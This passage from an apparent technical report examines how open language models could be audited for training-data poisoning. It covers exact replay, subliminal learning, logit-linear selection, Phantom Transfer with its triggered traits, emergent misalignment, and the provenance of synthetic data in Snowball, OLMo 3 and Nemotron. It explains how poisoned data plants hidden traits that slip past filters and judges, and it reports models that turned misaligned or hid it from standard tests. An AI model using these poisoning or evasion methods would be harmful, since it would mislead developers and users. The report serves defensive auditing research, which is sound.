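A filter scores every document, so nobody has to think of a phrase to search for. The makers of Open-1B's source datasets used filters mainly to remove duplicates and low-quality pages. Gensyn's threshold for FineWeb-Edu kept only the quarter or so of pages that a classifier had rated most educational. Removing duplicates would help against an attacker who posted the same text 250 times. Neither kind of filter is likely to stop poisoned text that is varied and well written, which may score highly for quality.

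LAION's experience gives some idea of how much other data is lost when filtering for rare harmful material. For the less strict version of Re-LAION-5B, LAION removed about 65 million entries that had both a very high score for explicit content and suspicious words in the caption. That is roughly 29,000 entries for every link that had matched a hash. Many of the others were presumably pornographic, so not all of these removals were mistakes, and losing about 1% of the dataset did little harm.

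Even so, the filter would have missed some abuse images. LAION chose the cut-off because it believed all the identified images scored above it, but in its own log LAION mentions 92 samples from Thiel that scored lower. LAION concluded that filters alone weren't reliable enough and that other developers should also use lists of hashes of known abuse images. Developers have no such list for poison, so they can only plant test examples and count how many get through, which doesn't measure how much poison their filters miss in a real corpus.

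### Removing a document and running the training again

Once a search has turned up a suspicious document, exact replay allows an investigator to test what it did to the model. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) describes a similar procedure, known as exact unlearning, in which a developer rewinds training to the first step that used the unwanted data. For a model like Open-1B, the investigator would:

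1. use the seed to work out which training step read the document;
2. load the last checkpoint before that step;
3. replace the document with harmless text and run the rest of the training with everything else unchanged;
4. compare the new model's behaviour with that of the published one.

The replacement document has to contain exactly as many tokens as the original. Donaghy and colleagues joined Open-1B's documents end to end before cutting them into windows, so deleting one would shift all the text after it. The new run would then differ from the old one in thousands of later steps for reasons unrelated to the document's content.

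If the replacement is the right length, the document is the only thing the investigator changes between the two runs, and rounding noise can't explain the result. But even a harmless change to one document alters the weights slightly, and later steps may magnify the difference. The investigator should do another run that replaces an innocent document of the same length. If both replacements change the model's behaviour by similar amounts, the suspect document probably had no special effect.

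This would be expensive. Open-1B's training used about 32,000 H100 processor-hours. If the document first appeared halfway through, the rerun and the control run would each take about 16,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per processor-hour, the pair would cost about $64,000, or nearly twice as much if the poison was spread through the whole run. Investigating fine-tuning would cost much less. Rerunning all 300 steps would take less than half an hour at the speed Xia and colleagues measured for a model with 14 billion parameters.

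An investigator who expected a large effect might not need exact replay. With standard software, Gensyn's cluster could process the same 400 billion tokens in about four days, so it could complete six ordinary reruns in the time one exact replay takes. Six runs would show roughly how much the results vary by chance, and a strong backdoor would probably stand out. But exact replay proves when the published model was trained on the document. It also lets a sceptic repeat the experiment and get the same weights, which matters if the developer disputes the finding.

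As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an investigation of this kind using exact replay. Donaghy and colleagues report repeating steps only with the original data.

Legal problems could also prevent a full replay. After Stanford's report, LAION said that data protection law required the immediate deletion of the abuse images. If someone found illegal material in a corpus like Open-1B's, the publisher would have to delete it, and outsiders could no longer replay the steps that had used it. They could resume at the next checkpoint, but the gap would be large enough to hide an edit to the weights. An organisation with legal permission to keep the deleted material would have to replay those steps and publish the result to close the gap.

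## Subliminal learning: traits carried by harmless-looking synthetic data

Stanford's search worked because somebody could look at a suspect image and confirm what was wrong with it. But some training data changes a model's behaviour even though every item looks harmless and has nothing to do with the change. Most known cases involve synthetic data, which another model has written, rewritten or labelled. Researchers call the model that produces the data the teacher and the model that trains on it the student.

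In July 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a trait of its teacher from data that appears unrelated to the trait. *Nature* published their work in April 2026. Makers of fully open models use a lot of synthetic data, as the next section explains, so an auditor who has replayed every training step may still be looking at a corpus that transmits traits in this way.

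### How a student acquires its teacher's trait

Cloud and colleagues' best-known experiment had five steps:

1. They gave the teacher a trait through a system prompt, a standing instruction that a model receives before the user's question. One such prompt told it that it loved owls.
2. They asked the teacher to do something unrelated, such as continuing a list of random numbers.
3. They discarded responses that were in the wrong format or referred to the trait.
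4. They fine-tuned the student, a copy of the same model without the system prompt, on the remaining responses.
5. They asked the student for its favourite animal.

The student named owls much more often than before. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original experiments also passed on misalignment, a tendency towards harmful or hostile answers, through step-by-step solutions to maths problems.

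Egan and colleagues tested ten kinds of data on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, including lists of names and minerals, program code and news summaries. Animal preferences transferred through all ten, but unevenly. After training on 10,000 news summaries, a student model whose teacher preferred whales named whales almost every time, while a preference for giraffes didn't transfer at all. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same effect in models that process images.

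The results also vary between research teams. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on 30,000 number lists, after which it named the teacher's animal nearly 100% of the time. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, trained the same model on 10,000 lists and saw very little change. When they added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt, the trait transferred. Data that leaves one student unchanged may therefore affect another student, or the same student after a small change to the setup.

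### Why the starting weights matter

A toy model with two weights, u and v, shows how unrelated data can carry a trait. Both weights start at 0. The model's answer to a question about numbers is u + v, and its preference for owls is v. The teacher is a copy with v raised to 1, which raises its preference for owls to 1 and, as a side effect, changes its answer to the number question from 0 to 1.

The student starts with both weights at 0 and trains only on the teacher's answer to the number question. Both weights affect that answer equally, so training raises them equally and stops when each is 0.5. The student now gives the same number as the teacher and has half the teacher's preference for owls, although its training data never mentioned owls.

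Suppose instead the student is a different model, whose answer to the number question is u − v. Training on the same data moves u to 0.5 and v to −0.5, so its preference for owls falls. In a real network, the starting weights largely determine how each weight affects each answer, which is why the student has to start out like the teacher.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version. If teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. The reason is easiest to see if training minimises squared error. Let t be the small change that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the table of how each output responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jt, and a training step moves the student's weights by a multiple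 of JᵀJt. The overlap between this movement and t is

t · JᵀJt = |Jt|²

A square can't be negative, so a single small step never moves the student away from the teacher. The theorem covers only that one step, and moving towards the teacher doesn't guarantee that the student acquires a particular trait.

The experiments mostly fit this explanation. When Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o, which belongs to a different family, the effect almost disappeared.

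Hadley and Gultepe asked whether the numbers carry a faint meaning. A model that loves cats might, for example, write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. They added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student, which should have blurred these associations and weakened the effect, but it became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma, a small Google model, and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. They conclude that arbitrary quirks shared by teacher and student carry much of the signal. If so, searching the lists for a hidden meaning is unlikely to work, and the language models that Cloud and colleagues asked to search failed to find one.

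### Choosing examples instead of writing them

A dataset can carry a trait even if nobody wrote any of it for that purpose. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) shows this with logit-linear selection, a method that selects from existing examples.

They used preference data, in which each example has a prompt p, a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻. Training on it makes a model more likely to write responses like the preferred ones. To plant a trait, they describe it in a system prompt s and have a model score every example:

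score = [log P(r⁺ | s, p) − log P(r⁻ | s, p)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

P is the probability that the scoring model assigns to a response, so the score measures how much the system prompt strengthens the model's preference for r⁺. Suppose the model is twice as likely to write r⁺ as r⁻ without the system prompt, and three times as likely with a system prompt to love owls. The score is then log 3 − log 2, or about 0.41. Aden-Ali and colleagues keep the highest-scoring examples and train a student on them without the system prompt.

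Each example pushes the model only slightly towards the trait, but the pushes add up. Suppose the average push is 0.02 units, with random variation of about 1 unit. Over 100 examples, the total push is 2 units and the random variation is about 10, large enough to hide the trait. Over 25,000 examples, the total push is 500 units and the random variation is only about 158.

Some students trained this way answered in Spanish, although the data contained no Spanish. Others acquired animal preferences or the persona of an evil ruler. The effects also appeared in students from other model families. Hu, Koyejo and Potts repeated the method with OLMo 2 1B as the scoring model, selecting 25,000 of about 740,000 pairs from a public preference dataset. The selected pairs made students more flattering or more malicious than a random selection did. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026), their notes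 on a lecture by one of the method's inventors, Syla and Li caution against thinking of this as a coded message. They say the data brings out tendencies that the student already had.

Comparing such a dataset with its public source would not expose the attack, because every example comes from the source and it is normal for many to be missing after filtering. The evidence is in the rule used to choose the examples. Quality-scoring models also selected much of Open-1B's corpus, so a similar attack on pretraining data is conceivable. But Aden-Ali and colleagues expect selection to work less well outside preference data, because other fine-tuning datasets are often less varied.

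### Phantom Transfer and the failure of filters

The number-list experiments need a teacher and student with the same starting weights, which makes the method less useful to an attacker. *Phantom Transfer*, published in February 2026 and later revised, reports an attack without this restriction. Training on short, ordinary-looking answers to general questions made students favour Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom.

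The main experiments used two teachers, Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1, and four students, including the fully open OLMo 2. The attack worked in nearly every combination, although GPT-4.1's data in favour of Stalin was ineffective. In further tests with data from Gemma 3, the attack succeeded on 96% of questions about Reagan in Qwen3-14B and 74% in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 6% in Gemma 4. Students trained on clean data scored zero.

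The researchers then tried to filter out the poisoned examples. Their main filters looked for unusual word frequencies or had a language model judge the examples. In the most favourable version, the researchers told the judge the target and how the attack worked. No main filter flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same rate as for clean ones. The filters did work on a dataset with a conspicuous trigger word, where they caught every poisoned example.

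They also tried having another model paraphrase every answer. The table shows how often students named the target as their favourite:

| Student and target | 10% of examples removed at random | Filtered by a judge that knew the attack | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1, Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
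| GPT-4.1 mini, Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

*Phantom Transfer* is too pessimistic about paraphrasing when it describes even the strongest defences as producing only marginal reductions. Paraphrasing cut the Reagan result in GPT-4.1 mini by more than two-thirds, but it didn't stop the attack, and in one case the effect grew.

The experiments also favoured the attacker. Most of the datasets contained only poisoned examples, whereas a real attacker would usually control only part of a developer's data. The effect depended on the share of poisoned examples, so mixing in clean data should weaken it. The attacks targeted mild preferences, and the method needs a dataset in which short answers are normal. The researchers thought the examples looked harmless but didn't formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

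More harmful traits can spread in a similar way. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained student models on stories and program code from which filters had removed every reference to the group concerned. It tested the students with questions such as who probably planted a bomb, where the right answer is "unknown" because the question doesn't give enough information. On a scale of stereotyped answers, the scores of students trained on the stories rose by an average of 25.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 19.5 for Mistral 7B and 16.4 for OLMo 2 7B. These increases are based on the highest scores at any point in training. Because they are measured against the original models, fine-tuning in general may account for part of them.

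### When clean data makes the poison stronger

Diluting poisoned data with clean data doesn't always help. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model instructed to always answer in German wrote 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. A student trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 clean lists, written for other users by a teacher without the German instruction, the student answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

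In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so training can attribute the German trait to either. It tends to settle on the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without the trait, which leaves only the name to explain it. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model, in which the share of the trait that reaches the student is

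L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c measure how much evidence training needs before it attaches the trait to the task or to the name. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% when 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added. The model doesn't explain why a large enough number of poisoned examples sometimes worked without clean data.

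An attacker still needs a minimum amount of poisoned data, about 500 lists in this experiment. But an auditor who tests a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone could wrongly conclude that it is harmless. Exact replay avoids this mistake because the auditor can repeat the full training run without that dataset and leave everything else in place.

### Questioning the finished model

If reading the data doesn't help, an auditor can examine the trained model. *Phantom Transfer* asked models direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" and had GPT-5 judge whether something was wrong. The judge flagged the plain version of the attack in 100% of evaluations and a clean control in 30%.

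When a clean model fails 30% of the time, a single flag is hard to interpret. The auditor needs a clean model of the same kind for comparison, which is easier to get if the developer has published everything needed to train one. Petri, a tool that uses one model to probe another, hardly distinguished poisoned models from the control.

The researchers also made versions that showed the trait only after a trigger, so that a mention of Reagan led the model to favour Catholicism. Direct questioning did much worse on these, presumably because few of the auditor's questions contained the trigger.

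### Recovering the trait from the data

Researchers have since found ways to discover a hidden trait without knowing what to look for. In September 2026, Hu, Koyejo and Potts published SALVE, which tries to reconstruct the system prompt behind a dataset. A model should find the teacher's answers easiest to predict when it has the same prompt as the teacher. For any candidate prompt s, the average prediction error is

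error(s) = H + D(s)

H is the randomness in the teacher's answers, which no prompt can remove. D(s) is the mismatch between the teacher's probabilities and the model's probabilities under prompt s. It is zero for the real prompt and positive for any prompt that leads to different predictions.

Nobody can try every possible prompt, so SALVE first searches for a "soft prompt", a set of 128 adjustable vectors that takes the place of words. It then asks the model to put the soft prompt into words, generates many candidate sentences, and keeps those that best predict the data. In tests on number lists from teachers that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of the 20 recovered prompts named the right animal, while seven conventional search methods never did. SALVE also recovered traits from data that had not changed the student, so it can expose a risk that a test of the student would miss.

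These tests suited SALVE well because a single prompt had created each trait and SALVE used the same model as the teacher. Hu, Koyejo and Potts report that SALVE also works when the data is mixed with unrelated data. On preference data selected by another model, at least one of three attempts usually recovered a revealing prompt, while randomly selected data almost always gave generic prompts. The recovered prompts can contain invented details, such as a warning about carbohydrates in one case, and may describe only a dataset's strongest effect.

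*Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) looks for a pattern across a whole dataset, because each example carries too little evidence. Jürß and Liò convert every answer into a vector that represents its meaning, subtract the vectors for clean models' answers to the same prompts, and average the differences. They then check which topic words in a large vocabulary are closest to the result. When they had a clean copy of the teacher, a word related to the hidden target was among the 20 closest in 97% of cases. When they didn't know the teacher and used other models instead, this fell to 57%. The words often gave only the general topic, such as religion rather than Catholicism. They tested only fully poisoned datasets.

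STIFLE, published by Egan and colleagues in October 2026, examines changes in weights instead of text. The auditor needs several datasets from the same teacher. They fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each dataset and record how the weights change. Code and news summaries should teach different skills, but the teacher's hidden trait should change the weights in much the same way each time.

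Suppose three datasets move the weights by 10, 2 and 6 units in a direction that represents some skill, and by 1.1, 1.1 and 0.8 in the direction of the trait. The average changes are 6 and 1, so the skill dominates. STIFLE divides each average by the variance between datasets, which is about 10.7 for the skill and 0.02 for the trait. The results are about 0.56 and 50, and the trait now stands out. With many directions at once, the formula is

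û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / |S⁻¹Δ̄|

where Δ̄ is the average change in the weights, S is the matrix of variances and covariances between datasets, and û is the estimated direction of the trait.

Removing the change in that direction from a student's weights suppressed its animal preference and left its task performance almost intact. Making the change much larger led the student to mention the animal even when asked unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. An auditor can use this effect to identify the trait.

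STIFLE always returns a direction, even when there is no trait, so somebody has to interpret the result. Egan and colleagues tested it only on Qwen2.5-7B with small adapters, sets of extra weights that developers often train instead of the full model. They left trigger-dependent traits for future work.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Result in tests | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALVE | The dataset and a model's weights | 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the trait | Traits that no single prompt describes |
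| Jürß and Liò's comparison | The dataset and, ideally, a clean copy of the teacher | Related word found in 97% of cases, or 57% if the teacher was unknown | Partly poisoned datasets |
| STIFLE | Several datasets from one teacher and the student's base model | Found and suppressed animal preferences | Triggered traits and other models |

### Publishing how the data was made

In all the experiments so far, the trait comes from how somebody produced or selected the data. In the owl experiment, it comes from one line of plain English in the teacher's system prompt. If a developer trained a model on the number lists and published only the lists, that line would be missing. Anyone who replayed the training would get matching weights, and anyone who read the corpus would find only numbers. Claim 1, that the published inputs produce the weights, would be true, but neither check could explain the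 model's trait.

If the developer also published the teacher's weights, its system prompt, the questions it answered, the random seeds and the filtering code, an auditor could read the instruction to love owls. The developer could publish a false prompt, but an auditor who reran the teacher with it would get different lists. For selected data, the developer would have to publish the full pool of examples and the scoring rule, including any system prompt the rule uses, so that an auditor could repeat the selection.

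This is an inference from the experiments, and none of these research teams tested it as a defence.

Some of their results do support it. Jürß and Liò did much better when they knew which model had produced the data. In Hu, Koyejo and Potts's tests, Qwen's prediction error on the number lists was 0.410 with the system prompt used to generate them and 0.516 with its standard prompt. An auditor could therefore test a declared prompt without regenerating the data exactly, by checking whether the model predicts the data better with a different prompt.

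Rerunning the generation step would not be enough if the trait were in the teacher's weights, as it was for some of the teachers Cloud and colleagues used, which had acquired a trait through fine-tuning. The published prompt would be harmless, and a rerun would reproduce the same data with the same hidden trait. Thompson's compromised compiler similarly turns clean source code into a compromised program. The auditor would also have to examine the teacher's training, and that of any earlier model that supplied the teacher's data.

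### Effects that nobody planted

Some fine-tuning data changes a model in ways that people reading the data wouldn't expect, even when no teacher model is passing on its traits. In February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

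*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards for their interesting results, but 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it consistently, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The misalignment also appeared late in training. In five of the seven runs where it occurred, the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task first. Outsiders could look for a similar turning point in any model whose developer publishes regular checkpoints.

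Other kinds of data have similar effects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports misalignment after training on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and reviewers are more likely to miss subtle errors. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% for models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data.

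Mixing in good data can hide misalignment from standard tests. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, trained on 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation, gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 22.3% when a system prompt asked it to format its answers like code. Stating a harmless reason for the insecure code in the training data did not prevent the effect either. Betley and colleagues had earlier found no misalignment after training on a dataset in which users ask for insecure code for teaching purposes. When the 2026 paper retested that dataset, GPT-4.1 showed a significant amount of misalignment on test questions that resembled the training data.

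Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) later used harmless data to study what they call weird generalization. One dataset pairs numbers with city names, so that a request for a place related to the number 91 gets the answer "Danzig". *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B began to express German nationalism unprompted after training on such pairs, although the data contained no nationalist text.

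In another dataset, each prompt requests the name of a bird and each response gives one of 208 obsolete names. After training on it, GPT-4.1 adopted the persona of someone from the 19th century. Clarke and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B and put the name Michael in front of each request. The persona appeared in 8.1% of answers to Michael when they trained the model on the obsolete names alone, and in 71.9% when the training data also included requests from other users, answered with current bird names.

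All the names in Clarke and colleagues' version came from Audubon's *Birds of America*, published in 1838. An auditor could trace every answer to its page and confirm that no model had written it. Claims 2 and 3 would hold for the bird names, since their origin is known and none is harmful. The auditor would still have to test the trained model to learn that it talks as if it were living in the 19th century.

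## Marin Snowball and OLMo 3: where an open model's synthetic data comes from

The bird names came straight from a printed book, so tracing them took one step. Much of the text used to train today's fully open models takes more steps to trace, because other models wrote, rewrote, translated or selected it. Claim 2, that the corpus is complete and its origin is known, then depends on where those models came from.

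Few developers publish enough for outsiders to trace where a model's synthetic data comes from. Ben Recht, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, knows of only two initiatives committed to opening everything, Marin and the Allen Institute for AI, and counts NVIDIA as open "to some extent" (Recht 2026, in *The World Is Something We Make*). If even these developers' models depend on models trained on private corpora, others probably do too.

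### Snowball

Marin began in 2024 and now belongs to the research organisation Open Athena. Its Snowball model has 67 billion parameters, with about 2 billion active for any one token, and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Feuer (2026) announced version 0.1 in *Post-Training in the Open* on 29 October and promised a full technical report in November. The report did not appear to be out as of early December.

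Marin can account for most of the pretraining text. Open Athena's *Snowball Hugging Face row replay* lists the public file and row behind 11.2 billion of the 11.7 billion documents kept for the run, or between 90.4% and 92.9% of the tokens. The largest gap is a Japanese dataset with about 3.4% of the tokens. The list shows which documents were in the store, but Open Athena says it doesn't prove which tokens each training step read. The check on the source files compared their lengths, not their hashes, so it would miss a changed file of the same length.

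Unlike Gensyn, Marin doesn't republish the text. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) defends this policy because it leaves the creators of a dataset in control. For example, if programmers ask Hugging Face to remove their code from the Stack v3, Marin's later downloads won't include it. Held accepts that this makes the overall dataset impossible to reproduce exactly.

It's possible to know which public dataset a document came from without knowing who or what wrote it. The datasets Marin has used across its pretraining runs include at least 6 trillion tokens of model-written or model-translated text, nearly all of it from NVIDIA. The largest block is about 2.1 trillion tokens of web pages that a model rewrote. A much smaller dataset contains answers from gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights and private training data. These totals cover several runs and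 include duplicates that were later removed, so they don't give Snowball's share. An outsider could work out that share from Open Athena's source table, which gives token counts for each dataset.

A model also graded the text, and every document in Snowball's store carries a topic and a quality band. Held describes a version of the system built for a larger model, in which 40 topics and five quality bands make 200 groups. More than 1,000 small training runs help decide how often to sample each group. Marin (2026) published the quality scorer for its August data mix, with a hash of every file, so an auditor can repeat the scoring. But Marin doesn't say in the description who or what graded the examples used to train the scorer.

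Post-training is more complicated. According to Feuer, the team trained more than 100 models, and version 0.1 descends from a family of 14 of them, joined by 15 links. Some links are supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. Others are reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, preference training on single tokens, or merging, which combines the weights of several models. Marin tracks the data and code for each model, so an auditor can trace how the models are related, but still has to check every fine-tuning link for teacher models.

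The search may find datasets like those used to fine-tune an earlier model, Marin 8B Instruct. NVIDIA's catalogue lists Bespoke-Stratos-17k and dolphin-r1 among them. DeepSeek R1 generated the answers in Bespoke-Stratos-17k and many of those in dolphin-r1, which also contains answers from Google's Gemini. DeepSeek published R1's weights but not its training data, and Google published neither for Gemini.

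### OLMo 3

The Allen Institute's OLMo 3 depends less on other models in pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the 6-trillion-token pretraining mix as natural data from crawled sources. About 14% of the tokens come from a large collection of academic PDFs. olmOCR, a model the institute had trained to imitate transcriptions by OpenAI's GPT-4o, converted these to plain text. This dependence on a private model is mild because anyone with the original PDF can compare it with the transcription.

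Two shorter stages follow. Midtraining, on 100 billion tokens, deliberately adds instructions and "thinking traces", which are worked reasoning of the kind that models generate. The 7-billion-parameter version is then trained on another 50 billion tokens for handling long documents. Even if models had generated all the text in both stages, it would make up about 2.5% of the base model's training tokens. The poisoning experiments showed that even a small share can matter, and these tokens come late in training.

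Other models generated much of OLMo 3's post-training data. The fine-tuning data for OLMo 3 Think, the version that reasons before answering, includes synthetic examples with long thinking traces, some of them from Alibaba's QwQ-32B. For preference training, the institute paired answers from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B with worse ones from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, and trained OLMo to prefer the larger model's answers. Traits that both Qwen models share may partly cancel out, since this training rewards only the differences between their answers. Alibaba has published the weights of all three models but none of their training data.

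Ettinger and colleagues write that the release gives access to "every stage, checkpoint, datapoint, and dependency required to create it". This is true of the data and the institute's own code, but not of every dependency, because OLMo 3 Think depends partly on the Qwen corpora, which nobody outside Alibaba can see.

One advantage of the release over Open-1B is that the institute published both the final mix and the 9-trillion-token pool from which it selected the pretraining text. An auditor with the selection code can repeat the selection and see which documents the institute left out.

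### NVIDIA's Nemotron

NVIDIA relies on synthetic text from the start and documents it fairly openly. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) lists a release of more than 6 trillion tokens, the majority of that model's pretraining data. The release contains web pages rephrased by Qwen3-30B-A3B, another Alibaba model, as well as questions and answers about program code and question-and-answer text translated into 15 languages. A language model also cleaned up the pages in a maths collection of 133 billion tokens and put the equations into a standard form.

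NVIDIA says it trained the later Nemotron 3 Nano on crawled and synthetic data and has released "major portions" of the corpus. An outsider can't rerun the training with only part of the data, so these models fail claim 1 regardless of their teacher models.

The post-training data is even more synthetic. NVIDIA's *Build Custom Reasoning Models with Advanced, Open Post-Training Datasets* describes 30 million synthetic examples and calls the process distillation from a "cohort of LLM teachers", which includes DeepSeek R1 and several Qwen models. Marin also depends on these models whenever it trains on NVIDIA's datasets.

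### The filters behind Open-1B

Open-1B doesn't avoid the problem, even though its developers didn't generate any text for it. DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu supply 80% of its tokens, and both datasets relied on filters trained on model output.

Hugging Face built FineWeb-Edu by using Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model with public weights but a private training corpus, to rate more than 400,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. It then trained a small classifier to predict those ratings, and Donaghy and colleagues used the classifier's scores to select pages.

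DCLM-Baseline uses a simpler classifier, based on words and pairs of words and trained on about 200,000 examples of good text and as many random web pages. The dataset keeps the 10% of pages that most resembled the good examples. Those examples came from a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain language and from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by GPT-4. Two-thirds of Open-1B's training text was therefore selected partly because it resembles popular Reddit posts or the output of a private OpenAI model.

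This kind of filter is common because large models are too slow to rate every document. *TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers often ask language models to rate documents but can't do so for billions of them, so they use classifiers that need less compute. Essential AI's *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (2025) labels 24 trillion tokens with a model of half a billion parameters. That model's agreement with other annotators is within 3% of the level reached by Alibaba's much larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

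A teacher has less influence when it filters pages than when it rewrites them, because a filter can only keep or drop a page. The work on preference data showed that selection alone can still transmit a trait, though nobody has demonstrated this with a general quality score on web pages. Filters are also easier to check. Hugging Face published both its classifier and Llama's ratings, so an auditor can rerun the classifier and have people review a sample of the ratings. Small rounding differences would affect only pages very close to the cut-off.

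### Regenerating a synthetic dataset

A bitwise reproduction of a model doesn't require anyone to regenerate its synthetic data, because the rerun can read the published text. Regeneration answers a separate question, whether the text really came from the declared teacher and prompts. To get the same text again, an auditor would:

1. load the exact weights of the teacher, at the same numerical precision;
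2. supply the same prompts, including the system prompt and any source document the teacher had to rewrite;
3. apply the same sampling settings, such as the temperature and maximum length;
4. use the same random seed and the same random number generator;
5. run inference software that produces identical bits;
6. repeat the filtering, with the same version of any model that judged the answers.

Steps 3 to 5 interact. A language model gives each possible next token i a score zᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

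P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, and a higher value makes unlikely tokens more likely. The software then draws a random number between 0 and 1 to pick a token. Suppose "ship" covers the range from 0 to 0.5, "boat" covers the rest, and the seed gives 0.4999999, so the teacher writes "ship". If rounding on another machine moves the boundary to 0.4999998, the teacher writes "boat", and the rest of the answer may differ because each token depends on those before it.

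Longer outputs are more likely to contain such a slip. If rounding changes one token in 100,000, about 1% of 1,000-token answers will differ from the originals, as will about 18% of 20,000-token reasoning traces. A mismatch in an ordinary rerun is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty.

An auditor with the seeds could avoid most of this by checking one token at a time. For each token, the auditor gives the teacher the published text that precedes it, computes which token the seed should select, compares that with the published token, and continues from the published one. A rounding error then affects one token instead of the rest of the answer. Mismatches would be rare and scattered if the dataset was generated as described, but common if the text came from a different teacher or prompt.

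Developers seldom publish everything this requires:

| Ingredient | Open-weight teacher | Hosted teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the teacher | Usually published | Usually published, sometimes without the exact version |
| Weights | Public | Private |
| Prompts | Often published as templates, less often in full | The same, but the provider may add hidden instructions |
| Sampling settings | Sometimes published | Sometimes published |
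| Seeds | Rarely published | Rarely published, and of limited use |
| Exact inference software | Rarely recorded | Private |

Regeneration also takes a lot of computing. Training needs roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, and generation needs about two. By this estimate, Snowball's pretraining took about 1.2 × 10²³ operations. Regenerating a trillion tokens with a 32-billion-parameter teacher would take 6.4 × 10²², more than half as many. So auditors would normally have to check a random sample instead, which can show that the declared process produced most of the data but could easily miss a few hundred planted documents.

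If the teacher is a hosted model, which users can reach only through its owner's servers, the owner can change it or switch it off. OpenAI's interface accepts a seed, but OpenAI promises only a best effort at repeatable output. In 2023, Stanford researchers used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to write the 52,000 examples behind Alpaca, an early open assistant. OpenAI shut that model down in January 2024, so nobody outside the company can regenerate the examples. Anyone can still train on the saved text and get matching weights, but they have to trust the researchers about where it came from. Without the teacher, they can only study the text or its effects, for example with STIFLE.

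### A teacher's own teachers

Regenerating a dataset exactly establishes only claim 1, for a dataset instead of a model. Any hidden trait in the teacher's weights would still be in the regenerated text.

The auditor therefore has to examine the teacher's corpus, which may also contain synthetic data. For example, some of the text available to Marin consists of web pages that Qwen3-30B-A3B rephrased for NVIDIA. Alibaba reports that earlier models, including Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder, generated trillions of tokens of training data for the Qwen3 family. Alibaba hasn't published the training corpus of any of these models, so an outsider can identify the earlier models but can't inspect the data they were trained on.

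The filters also depend on earlier models. Llama 3 graded pages for FineWeb-Edu, and Meta had used Llama 2 to produce training data for the quality classifiers that selected Llama 3's own text. Llama 2, released three years earlier, therefore indirectly influenced which text entered Open-1B's corpus.

Every such chain of teacher models ends, because the first language models learned only from human text. Bootstrappable builds deal with a similar regress among compilers by starting from a program short enough to read. An auditor tracing a model's synthetic data could stop at several unrelated teachers, at human-written text, or at a teacher whose training anyone can reproduce.

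### Using several unrelated teachers

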